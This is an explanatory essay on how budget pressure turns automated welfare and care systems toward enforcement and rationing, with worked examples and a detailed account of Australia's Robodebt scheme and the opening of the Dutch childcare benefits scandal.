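# How institutional pressure turns automated public services and AI systems toward enforcement and rationing

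## What repurposing means and how institutional pressure causes it

Governments and insurers now automate much of the routine work of public benefits and care. Their systems check whether a person qualifies for a payment, calculate its amount, estimate how much help a frail person needs at home, or predict when a patient will be well enough to leave a nursing facility. Officially, the aim is nearly always better service. In the United Nations *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2019) found that the move to digital welfare has often come with deep budget cuts, fewer eligible people and stronger sanctions.

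Six cases illustrate this repurposing. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts from averaged income data. The Australian government also removed assessors' power to overrule an algorithm that sets older people's home support. The Dutch tax authority ruined families over childcare benefits. Michigan's MiDAS system automatically issued fraud findings against unemployed workers, and US immigration officers used a risk tool that stopped recommending release from detention. Patients' families have accused a US insurer in court of using a prediction tool, nH Predict, to cut nursing care short. In each case the institution was trying to save money or look tough, and it used a system with a helpful or at least neutral justification to do so, though the evidence for this reading is much stronger in some cases than in others.

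Repurposing means changing a system's settings, or how its output is used, so that the system serves a different aim from the one its builders or sponsors stated. In the six cases, the new aim is enforcement or rationing. Enforcement means using a system to find, penalise or detain people, or to recover money from them. Rationing means using a system to limit how much of a service people receive, so that spending stays within a set amount.

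Rationing is harder to see than enforcement because nobody is accused of anything. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) illustrates it with a simple model. An agency sorts people into ranked categories of need and serves the highest category first, then the next, until the money runs out. Everyone in the category where it runs out has an equal chance at the remaining places. Suppose 100 people are in the top category, 200 in the middle and 300 at the bottom, and the budget covers 250. Everyone in the top category gets the service, people in the middle have a 75% chance (150 places for 200 people), and people at the bottom get nothing. If the budget covers only 150, the top category is still fully served, but the chance for people in the middle falls to 25%, even though nobody's needs or scores have changed. Moon and Guha also show that, under strict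 ranking, the relative gap between population groups' chances can grow without limit as resources shrink.

An agency repurposes a tool when it justifies the tool as a measure of need and then sets it to fit a budget. Some rationing is unavoidable wherever money is short, and an agency that openly ranks people for scarce places isn't repurposing anything.

### What repurposing is not

Some systems are harmful from the start. *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, describes an American health care risk score that used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money goes to the care of Black patients, the score rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. This harm came from the tool's original design rather than from repurposing. Robodebt and MiDAS are borderline cases, since catching overpayments was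 part of the plan for both.

A malfunction also differs from repurposing, because its errors serve nobody's purpose and an agency that finds them normally wants to fix them. In Ontario, Canada, the auditor-general reported in 2015 on 1,132 errors in eligibility and payment amounts under a new social assistance system, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. Alston notes that caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get fair results from the system. Sweden's employment service withdrew a digital system in 2018 after problems that had probably made as many as 15% of its decisions wrong. The distinction is harder to draw when an agency learns of the errors and keeps acting on them because they bring in money. That agency has moved some way towards repurposing the system, even if its technicians have not changed the code.

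Outsiders can also misuse a system, for instance by stealing claimants' records, but Alston distinguishes this from the danger that government agencies will share data with each other. Governments promise to keep each agency's data separate. Alston calls such promises largely illusory, because a change of government or "a real or imagined emergency" is enough to end the separation. The institution then makes the change itself, on its own authority and often legally, so security measures that would stop a thief do not prevent it.

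### Five changes that need no new software

The simplest way to repurpose a system is to use its output for something new. For example, a list of mismatches between tax and benefit records can give caseworkers leads to investigate, but an agency can instead send the list to a billing department that treats the mismatches as debts. A system can also gain new uses over time. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), a comparison of six American state and county systems, describes how New York's labour department introduced automated fraud detection for unemployment insurance as an emergency measure in 2020, made it permanent, and extended it to a separate fund for excluded workers.

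An agency can also lower the threshold for action. Many systems produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be before the agency acts. Lowering that threshold brings more people under suspicion without any change in their conduct. In a rationing system, the equivalent is raising the level of need at which help begins.

The third change removes the override, staff's power to replace the system's result with their own judgement. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes in detail an early and fairly mild example, the Dutch handling of speeding offences. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the number plate and a central agency's computers sent a fixed fine. The law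 no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, and at first the penalty notices did not carry the agency's telephone number.

An agency that claims a person owes it money would ordinarily have to prove the debt. When the burden of proof is reversed, the computer's inference stands unless the person disproves it, which may mean finding payslips from years ago or dealing with an online portal. The wording of a letter and a short deadline can reverse the burden without any change in the law. Alston describes a broader version, in which people approach the welfare state as applicants who must convince it that they are deserving, rather than as rights holders to whom it is accountable. According to one submission Alston cites, much of what looks like fraud comes from confusion, complicated rules and the inability to correct the resulting errors. A government that searches hard enough through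 records containing such errors will find inconsistencies to hold against people.

Finally, a finance ministry can attach money to the results. A savings target is an amount that a measure is expected to save or recover, entered in a budget before anyone knows what the measure will find. Under self-funding enforcement, checks or penalties have to pay for themselves or for the body that carries them out. Both create a reason to make the other four changes, without altering the system themselves. They also create a reason not to undo those changes, because every flag that staff withdraw now leaves a shortfall in someone's budget.

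### One flag as a phone call and as a debt

The damage these changes do depends on arithmetic that is easy to get wrong. Suppose 2% of the 100,000 people on a benefit have been overpaid, and a system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not overpaid | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

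Of the 11,600 flags, 9,800 (about 84%) are false positives. So few people were overpaid that the 10% of correctly paid people who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of overpaid people who are caught. An official could still truthfully say that the system classifies 90,000 of the 100,000 people correctly.

Whether 84% is tolerable depends on what the agency does with each flag. If it makes a ten-minute phone call, it spends about 1,900 hours, roughly one clerk's working year, and the 9,800 people flagged by mistake only have to answer a few questions. The agency bears nearly all the burden of its mistakes. If it instead issues a $1,000 debt for each flag, it demands $9.8 million from people who owe nothing and $1.8 million from people who owe it.

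Suppose the agency also reverses the burden of proof, and half of the wrongly flagged people pay because they cannot find the papers to disprove the debt. Their payments come to $4.9 million, more than twice what the agency was owed. If the budget had promised $5 million, the phone-call version would have missed the target because it could recover only $1.8 million. The version that issues debts collects $6.7 million and looks like a success. Lowering the threshold adds far more false flags than correct ones. If the system now catches 95% of the overpaid but wrongly flags 20% of the rest, the agency gains 100 correct flags and 9,800 false ones.

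For Dedyaev, the decisive question is who bears the loss from a false positive. Los Angeles County runs a programme that uses data from several agencies to predict who is at risk of homelessness and offers them help. When the prediction is wrong, somebody gets assistance they may not have needed. The system cannot issue penalties, so the county bears the loss. Over the four years that Dedyaev followed it, the programme did not shift towards control, although homelessness was a costly and politically sensitive problem throughout. This is a single case, and the main experimental evaluation of the programme had not yet appeared. Still, it counts against the claim that budget pressure alone turns a system that helps people into one that punishes them.

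### Why institutions make these changes

Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, described a habit of officials that he called displacement of goals. A bureaucracy needs reliable staff, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly. Staff become more devoted to the rules than their work requires and come to treat them as absolute. They then cannot adapt to cases the rule-makers did not foresee, so the discipline that makes the office efficient in general makes it fail in particular cases. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition, though under the American flag, had interrupted the required five years' residence.

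If Merton is right, we should expect staff to keep applying a system's results after its failures are plain, and to do so without malice. This explains part of repurposing, but Merton was writing about rules and career officials and said little about budgets. To explain a savings target, we have to stretch his idea to say that the amount recovered, at first a rough sign that payments are accurate, becomes the agency's purpose.

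Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of bureaucracy by where decisions are made. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official who meets the citizen has real discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official accepts or rejects what the computer proposes. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless the citizen objects. Dutch student grants went through all three. Officials once knew their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on, and one head of department refused a grant after seeing the applicant arrive by car. By the early 1980s, staff were formally responsible for each decision but in practice pressed a button to accept it. Later the computer decided alone. By then, discretion had passed to the system designers and legal staff who turned the law into decision trees and interpreted its vague terms.

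A change made in the design of an automated system reaches every claimant at once, and no official is placed to soften it in a hard case. It may also escape political notice. Bovens and Zouridis describe the Dutch transformation as insidious, since politicians approved new regulations and new computers but never openly debated where they led. The older arrangement could also be unfair, and the same grants office once awarded girls less because they could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. They worried about the law being applied too rigidly, and said less about an agency automating a calculation that the law does not permit.

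Function creep usually means the gradual spread of a system or its data to new uses, often without a fresh decision to allow it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more exactly as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. In the working-paper version, Koops explains that function creep differs from ordinary innovation because it changes the character of the system without the people responsible sufficiently acknowledging this, so the discussion it calls for never takes place. The sign of function creep is therefore a series of small steps, each presented as a continuation of what the system already does.

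Kornweitz objects that this treats the normal condition of algorithmic systems as an exception, because their makers build them to be adaptable. The objection applies well to databases and general tools such as face recognition, but less well to a formula that calculates one benefit. Dedyaev objects instead that "creep" describes a system doing more things, whereas an agency can also tighten a system that keeps doing the same thing, for example by letting the appeals process deteriorate. "Creep" also implies a change that goes unnoticed, so it does not fit a government that announces a savings measure in its budget. Repurposing, as defined above, covers both open and unnoticed decisions.

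Alston argues that the main cause is political. Welfare takes a large share of national budgets, its recipients have little power to resist, and digitisation looks benign, so governments can use it to disguise cuts that would otherwise meet opposition. If Alston is right, new systems will arrive together with spending cuts and focus on fraud out of proportion to its size, and governments will neglect to check whether the systems are legal. In 2019, while Robodebt was still running, Alston listed it as an example of that neglect. The report drew on country visits and some 60 submissions, and Alston concedes that it focuses on risks because plenty of others already promote the benefits. It is good evidence that the pattern exists in many countries, but not of how common it is.

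None of these accounts fully explains why repurposing so often moves systems towards control. Dedyaev argues that this happens because agencies can count money saved and violations detected within a budget year, but cannot count crises that never happened. New York's labour department publicised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure when the state comptroller's auditors asked for its basis. Dedyaev found a similar practice in Michigan, where officials presented the growth of a penalty fund as an achievement. But the pattern held only for systems that impose penalties. Punitive figures did not dominate in an Illinois programme that assigns patients to health plans, which suggests that the argument explains enforcement better than rationing. The study also calls for some caution because one researcher did all the coding, and one passage wrongly traces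 MiDAS, in use from 2013, to the pandemic.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

Most of the systems in the six cases are rule-based. People wrote the formula or scoring table, and the computer applies it, so these systems are not artificial intelligence in the current sense. Robodebt's central step, for example, was division. The exceptions are nH Predict and the model the Dutch tax authority used to choose which applications to check, both of which drew on patterns in past data.

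They are still relevant to AI, because none of the five changes depends on how a system produces its output. Dedyaev's comparison gives this some support. Programmes in Los Angeles County, in Washington State's support for young people leaving foster care, and in child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, all used broadly the same type of predictive risk scoring. They differed widely in how far they helped or controlled people. The fraud systems in Michigan and New York used different technology but ended up much alike.

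Machine learning makes some of these changes easier. A learned model usually produces a probability, so an agency can move the threshold for action without redrafting any rules. Machine learning also makes a reversed burden of proof harder to meet. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to publish their decision trees so that citizens could check them against the law. That is feasible with if/then rules, but a learned score may offer no such rule to read. Alston adds that agencies often keep the workings of their scores secret, and that the scores are based on the behaviour of a general population. Someone who has to disprove a score must therefore dispute a pattern found in other people's records.

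## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme under which the Australian government demanded welfare repayments from several hundred thousand people between 2015 and 2019. A computer inferred from tax records, often wrongly, that they had earned more than they had declared. Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and looked for overpayments, while the Department of Social Services oversaw the law and policy behind the payments. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, which heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations.

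### From a discrepancy to a debt

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared the income that employers reported to the tax office with the income that welfare recipients declared. According to the Royal Commission's overview chapter, which Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted, the department selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply more exact pay information. Officers occasionally averaged a person's income over a period, usually when the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

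The 2015 budget measure removed most of the checking. The computer still compared the employer's figure for a past financial year with the recipient's declarations. If they differed, Human Services wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient did not reply, could not show that the figure was misleading, or confirmed that the annual total was right, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the resulting amount was high enough to reduce the benefit. Human Services totalled the overpayments, usually added a 10% penalty and demanded the money. It could take instalments from a current benefit, seize a tax refund or call in private debt collectors.

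The measure also increased the number of cases. It covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, some fourteen times as many as officers had previously checked. The Royal Commission pointed out that the 20,000 or so files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money to be found. The new reviews therefore fell largely on people who were less likely to owe anything, or who owed little.

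These people now had to disprove the debt. Reviews reached back about five years, but the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Former recipients had often moved and never saw the letter. Those who logged in and confirmed their annual income received no warning that the system would average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those whose cases had gone through the online system.

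### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a single person earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the 2011–12 financial year, then loses the job and receives Newstart, the main unemployment payment at the time, for the other 13. The person correctly reports earning nothing while on Newstart. The employer tells the tax office that it paid A$13,000 during the year but gives no narrower dates. Spread evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, the A$13,000 comes to A$500 a fortnight.

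| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid | None | Full rate |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | None | A$244 |

Under the Newstart income test for that year, a recipient could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. Each dollar between A$62 and A$250 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. A fortnightly income of A$500 therefore cut the payment by A$94 plus A$150, or A$244. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$3,172 for a person who owes nothing, and the 10% penalty would raise the demand to A$3,489.20.

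The false debt comes entirely from the employer's inaccurate dates. If the employer had reported the 13 fortnights correctly, the system would have put A$1,000 in each of them and nothing in the rest. But employers only had to specify the financial year. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, was in almost the same position. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment for the next six.

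The Social Security Act based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, because the payments were meant to help people when they needed it. In a *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, tested how often an annual average would match people's actual fortnightly income. Whiteford used departmental data on people who received the main payments involved between 2010–11 and 2018–19. In a summary published by Austaxpolicy, Whiteford reports that among those with any income, fewer than 3% of people on youth payments had stable earnings over the year. The share was around 5% for Newstart and for the student payment Austudy, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200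 a fortnight.

These figures show that averaging was unreliable for nearly everyone it might be applied to. They do not show how large the errors were in the debts that Human Services issued, since an employer's dates could correct some of them. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts staff had worked out by hand, and found that just over 95% differed.

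### The savings target and the missing legal warning

The Liberal-National coalition won office in September 2013 with budget control and debt reduction as its second priority. Staff in the Human Services compliance branch soon came under pressure to do more reviews. A summary of the Royal Commission's findings, prepared by government lawyers and released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a general belief that social security was a reliable source of savings. In June 2014 the branch proposed averaging on a much larger scale. The proposal relied on a section of the Act that staff misread as general permission to average, although it allowed averaging only in specific circumstances.

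Lawyers at Social Services advised in late 2014 that a debt based on averaged annual income might not be consistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 one of the department's managers strongly advised against the plan. Scott Morrison, the new social services minister and later prime minister, said in an interview that month that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent Morrison a minute, a formal briefing that asked for authority to develop the scheme. Officials estimated it would save A$1.2 billion. They also passed on Social Services' advice that it would need a change in the law, although they did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and legislation.

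By 3 March Human Services had drafted a proposal for cabinet that omitted the legal warning. It still provided for 866,857 reviews and now put the savings at A$1.1 billion. Officials had removed every explicit reference to averaging and added assurances that no legislation was needed and that the department would not change how it assessed income. The cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as one of 51 from the social services portfolio. In the May budget the government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

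The Royal Commission inferred from the two sets of figures that nobody closely involved could have believed officials had dropped averaging or otherwise redesigned the scheme, since the number of reviews had not changed and the savings had barely moved. It also explained that an honest proposal would have been difficult because Parliament would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years before, and the government could expect opposition in Parliament and from the public.

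Once the savings were in the budget, evidence against the scheme had little effect. Human Services ran a two-phase pilot with 2,600 people in May and June 2015, and about 60% of them did not respond, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. When people didn't reply, the system would average their income by default, so the pilot clearly showed that most debts might rest on averaging alone. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but a manager stopped it. The Royal Commission suggested that Campbell may have preferred to hear the results orally, or that staff were afraid to deliver bad news. It found that stopping the scheme "was never an option" because of the continued focus on numbers and savings.

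### Warnings from 2016 to 2019

Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By December, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, explaining that averaging produced errors and that recipients could not be expected to find old pay records. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had been raising concerns inside the department since early 2016, wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with what Taylor had written.

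Tudge made some improvements. Staff had to complete a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, and for part of 2017 the department suspended averaging for people who had not completed a review. But averaging remained, and it contributed to between 52% and 66% of debts in the three financial years from 2017–18. Ministers meanwhile defended the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money. The Royal Commission judged that Tudge abused ministerial power by using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

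The best chance to stop the scheme came in January 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government administration, opened an inquiry that could examine whether Robodebt complied with the law. Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention their department's 2014 legal advice. They then asked a lawyer who had helped write that advice for a new opinion. The lawyer wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given a chance to provide information, but cited no law or case. Social Services sent the Ombudsman the new opinion and withheld the 2014 advice.

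The concealment nearly failed because Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the February 2015 minute, which referred to legislative change, and the Ombudsman's staff asked what had happened to that advice. Social Services then produced the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since changed the process so that recipients could correct the tax data. In fact, the original plan had already given them that opportunity. The Ombudsman accepted the department's position and reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited this report against anyone who questioned whether the scheme was legal.

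On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that averaging income did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Other members made similar rulings. Human Services did not appeal. It recalculated the debts of the people who had won but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not find out that people in their position were winning.

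A critical article published in April 2018 by Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal, led Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August the firm advised in draft that the department could not determine entitlement by averaging employers' figures. Social Services paid the bill, never asked for a final version and did nothing with the draft. When the Ombudsman planned to raise the legal question in a follow-up report in early 2019, Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, wrote that her department's legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section. Two weeks later the government's own solicitors gave Human Services draft advice that averaging could not establish a debt for someone with irregular income.

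The scheme ended because of litigation that officials could not settle case by case. Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and Human Services recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case. Amato filed a second challenge in June. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal counsel, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the relevant period. Officials took five weeks to tell the minister. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and it settled with Amato on terms that included a court declaration to the same effect.

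### Refunds, deaths and compensation

In May 2020 the government promised to refund all repayments of debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel whatever was still outstanding. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Counts of those affected vary. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* (2023) gives more than 400,000 people with unlawful debts. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* gives 526,000 and says none of them owed the money, but some recipients had been overpaid. The unlawful calculation could not show which recipients had been overpaid or by how much, and nobody knows how much of the recovered money was owed.

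The mothers of two young men told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. The commission described a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the letters. It was confident that there had been others, but acknowledged that no agency could reliably count them. By July 2017 Tudge knew that two families had named the scheme as a factor in a relative's death, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

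The first class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, began on the day the government abandoned averaging. The government settled it a year later, on the morning set for trial, for A$112 million on top of the refunds and without admitting liability. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called the scheme "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients of the settlement got less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50.

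Murphy also found that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later published legal advice and internal emails that the departments had kept to themselves, and claimants sought more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a case known as Knox, and a court approved the settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is more than the scheme's entire package was supposed to bring in.

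Compensation has been slow to arrive. In August 2026 the company that financed the lawsuit went to the appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). In September parliament passed a law to stop the compensation from reducing people's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). About 125,000 people stand to gain from the exemption, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

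### Two inquiries and their disagreement over Morrison

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's new federal National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy took up the case in April 2025. The NACC's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), appeared in March 2026 after private hearings with 39 witnesses. It found serious corrupt conduct by two officials and none by the other four people, who included Morrison and Campbell.

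The commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials in February 2015 that the revised proposal would not use averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

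The two inquiries reached different conclusions about Morrison. The Royal Commission reasoned that the February minute had informed him that the scheme needed new legislation. A month later he took a proposal to cabinet which stated, without explaining the change, that no new legislation was needed. The commission concluded that he should have asked why, and that by failing to do so he "allowed Cabinet to be misled". It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison dismissed the findings as "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence", in a statement quoted by The New Daily (2023). Holmes did accept that Social Services should have warned its minister about the legal problems.

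The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Morrison had no reason to be suspicious. It reasoned that departments often disagreed early in a project and settled their differences later. The February minute only allowed work to begin, while the heads of both departments backed the final proposal, and their backing served as a guarantee that they had dealt with every issue. Ministers on the committee sat for four to six hours at a time, over weeks of meetings, and relied on summaries from the finance department. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the commission argued that if he had asked, officials would probably have said that they now understood the scheme better and that it complied with the law.

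That last argument rests on a different reading of the facts. The Royal Commission believed Wilson would have told Morrison that Human Services had ostensibly given up averaging, which would have raised the question of how it could still make the savings. The anti-corruption commission concluded that by 25 March the two officials whom Withnell had misled knew averaging was still in the plan and had come to believe it was lawful. It also heard evidence that officers had long used averaging as a last resort when their own enquiries failed, but it did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison about this practice.

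Part of the conflict disappears because the anti-corruption commission was investigating dishonesty, and a minister can fail in the duty to inform cabinet properly without being dishonest. Its case that Morrison was not dishonest is reasonable, although it relies heavily on his own sworn evidence. Its finding that he bore no personal fault is less convincing. The possibility that officials might have given him a misleading answer is a poor reason for not asking, particularly since he had signed a document about the need for new legislation five weeks earlier. The commission also thought Morrison would have feared early exposure if he had known of a deception, but it took more than four years and two court cases before the government conceded the legal point.

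The inquiries also place the pressure at different levels. The Royal Commission traced it to the government's drive for savings and to Morrison's public and private statements of what he wanted. In its view, this explained why officials did not give him full advice. The anti-corruption commission accepted that Morrison never asked anyone to avoid legislation, and the officials who gave evidence on the point agreed. Its list of the main factors behind Withnell's conduct stops inside Human Services:

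- the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law;
- its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly;
- a rushed and unrealistic timetable;
- unreasonable pressure from Malisa Golightly, a deputy head of the department, to deliver on time and at the predicted cost.

The commission listed mainly personal failings by Wilson, such as not checking whether Human Services had kept its promise to avoid averaging. It thought competent independent legal advice would very probably have prevented cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

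Golightly had died before either inquiry began and could not respond. The Royal Commission had blamed Campbell for telling the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers not to deliver a critical report in 2017, but the anti-corruption commission held Golightly responsible for that too. Both accounts of the pressure can be true. Golightly could hardly have set the budget timetable alone, and officials who know that a minister has promised savings can leave out an obstacle without being told to. The anti-corruption commission examined the conduct of six people, and it agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments ran the scheme. Its findings clear Morrison of corruption, but they are weak evidence that political pressure played no part.

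### How far this was repurposing

Robodebt's stated aim from the start was to recover money, so it did not begin as a service to help people and later become a means of enforcement. This distinguishes it from Australia's aged care algorithm, which the government presented as a way to assess need. The older record matching was also a form of enforcement, but officers used it to find out whether a debt existed before they demanded payment.

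Robodebt arguably repurposed existing tools. Data matches, which had given officers leads, became the main proof of a debt. Income averaging, once an occasional fallback that recipients usually agreed to, became the default. Officials had used both to establish what a person really owed, but now used them to meet preset targets for the number of reviews and the amount saved. The department knew from its own 2014 analysis how rarely the new method gave the right amount.

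Both inquiries accepted that Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, two of the officials who first developed the idea, sincerely thought they were extending an existing practice. Up to that point, Robodebt resembles function creep as Koops defines it, a transformation that passes for continuity. The resemblance ends in early 2015, when Social Services objected and Human Services removed averaging from the description of the plan but still intended to use it.

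Budget pressure explains why the scheme began better than why it survived. By 2017 the online system had failed so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary staff, and it was apparent that the promised savings would never arrive. On financial grounds alone, the agency had good reason to stop. Most of the evidence from those later years points to concern about reputation: a minister was trying to save face, lawyers sensed that their superiors did not want to hear bad news, and managers feared that a report would leak. They had told cabinet, the Ombudsman and the public that the method was lawful, and they could not abandon it without admitting that it had never been lawful.

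## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch childcare allowance began as help for working parents. Between about 2009 and 2019, the tax authority that paid it demanded that parents repay whole years of allowance because of missing signatures and small unpaid bills. It also treated entire groups of families as suspects because of the childminding agency they used. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

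Two committees of the Dutch House of Representatives investigated the scandal and questioned witnesses under oath. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the first committee's report, reconstructs what ministers and senior officials knew and decided. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the second committee's report, looks for the causes.

### A service built to pay first and check later

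The allowance dates from 2005. The government paid part of a family's childcare bill, employers contributed, and parents paid a share known as the personal contribution. The law was meant to make it easier to combine work with raising children, according to the second committee's written answers to MPs in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024). The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the rules and held the budget. The tax authority, part of the Ministry of Finance, paid out this and three other allowances through its Benefits department.

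Parents received the allowance in advance. The government had introduced the benefits system in a hurry, mainly because a new health care system needed its own allowance, and until 2011 the department's computers could check claims only after payment, sometimes up to five years later. Fast payment made the allowance easy to use, but it also meant that parents could spend the money on childcare in good faith and learn years later that the state wanted it back.

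The law left officials little room to deal with such cases. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills and acts as the highest court in benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that an agency with so many payments to make had to process them mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt this. MPs drafted an amendment to add the clause but never voted on it. The benefits system therefore had no general hardship exception from the beginning, years before anyone used the system to pursue fraud.

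Two features of the allowance made this especially risky for poor families. It had more conditions than the other benefits, so parents had more ways to make a mistake. It also rose as income fell, so the parents with the least money usually faced the largest repayment demands.

### The turn towards fraud

In 2009 the tax authority began investigating several large childminding agencies. One of them, De Appelbloesem, offered parents childcare without requiring them to pay a share of the cost. Frans Weekers, who became state secretary (a junior minister) for finance in October 2010, found the case in his handover file. Officials had written that many of the irregularities were malicious, but that smooth-talking intermediaries had deceived some parents.

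Weekers joined a government that had promised to recover every benefit paid in error and to make large cuts at the tax authority, mostly through streamlining. He told the 2020 committee that the country was then in its worst economic crisis since the 1930s. The finance minister had warned the social affairs minister, Henk Kamp, that no more than €2.5 billion was available for childcare allowance.

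In November 2010 the House passed a motion asking the government to recover the money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. Kamp replied in January 2011 that the law made parents responsible for their own applications. He said that anyone an agency had deceived could take it to court, but De Appelbloesem had already been bankrupt for six months.

In April 2011 the cabinet published a plan for a simpler, more fraud-proof tax system. It wrote that one could even argue that "the services being provided have gone too far", because people could obtain advances with false information and the state then struggled to get the money back. Weekers told the committee that this referred to a 2006 political order to pay every claim first and check it later. He added, correctly, that large advances caused problems for people who later had to repay them. Earlier checks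 could have spared many parents a debt. But the government also raised the maximum fine to 100% of the amount involved, and parents who used far fewer hours of childcare than they had claimed in advance could also be fined.

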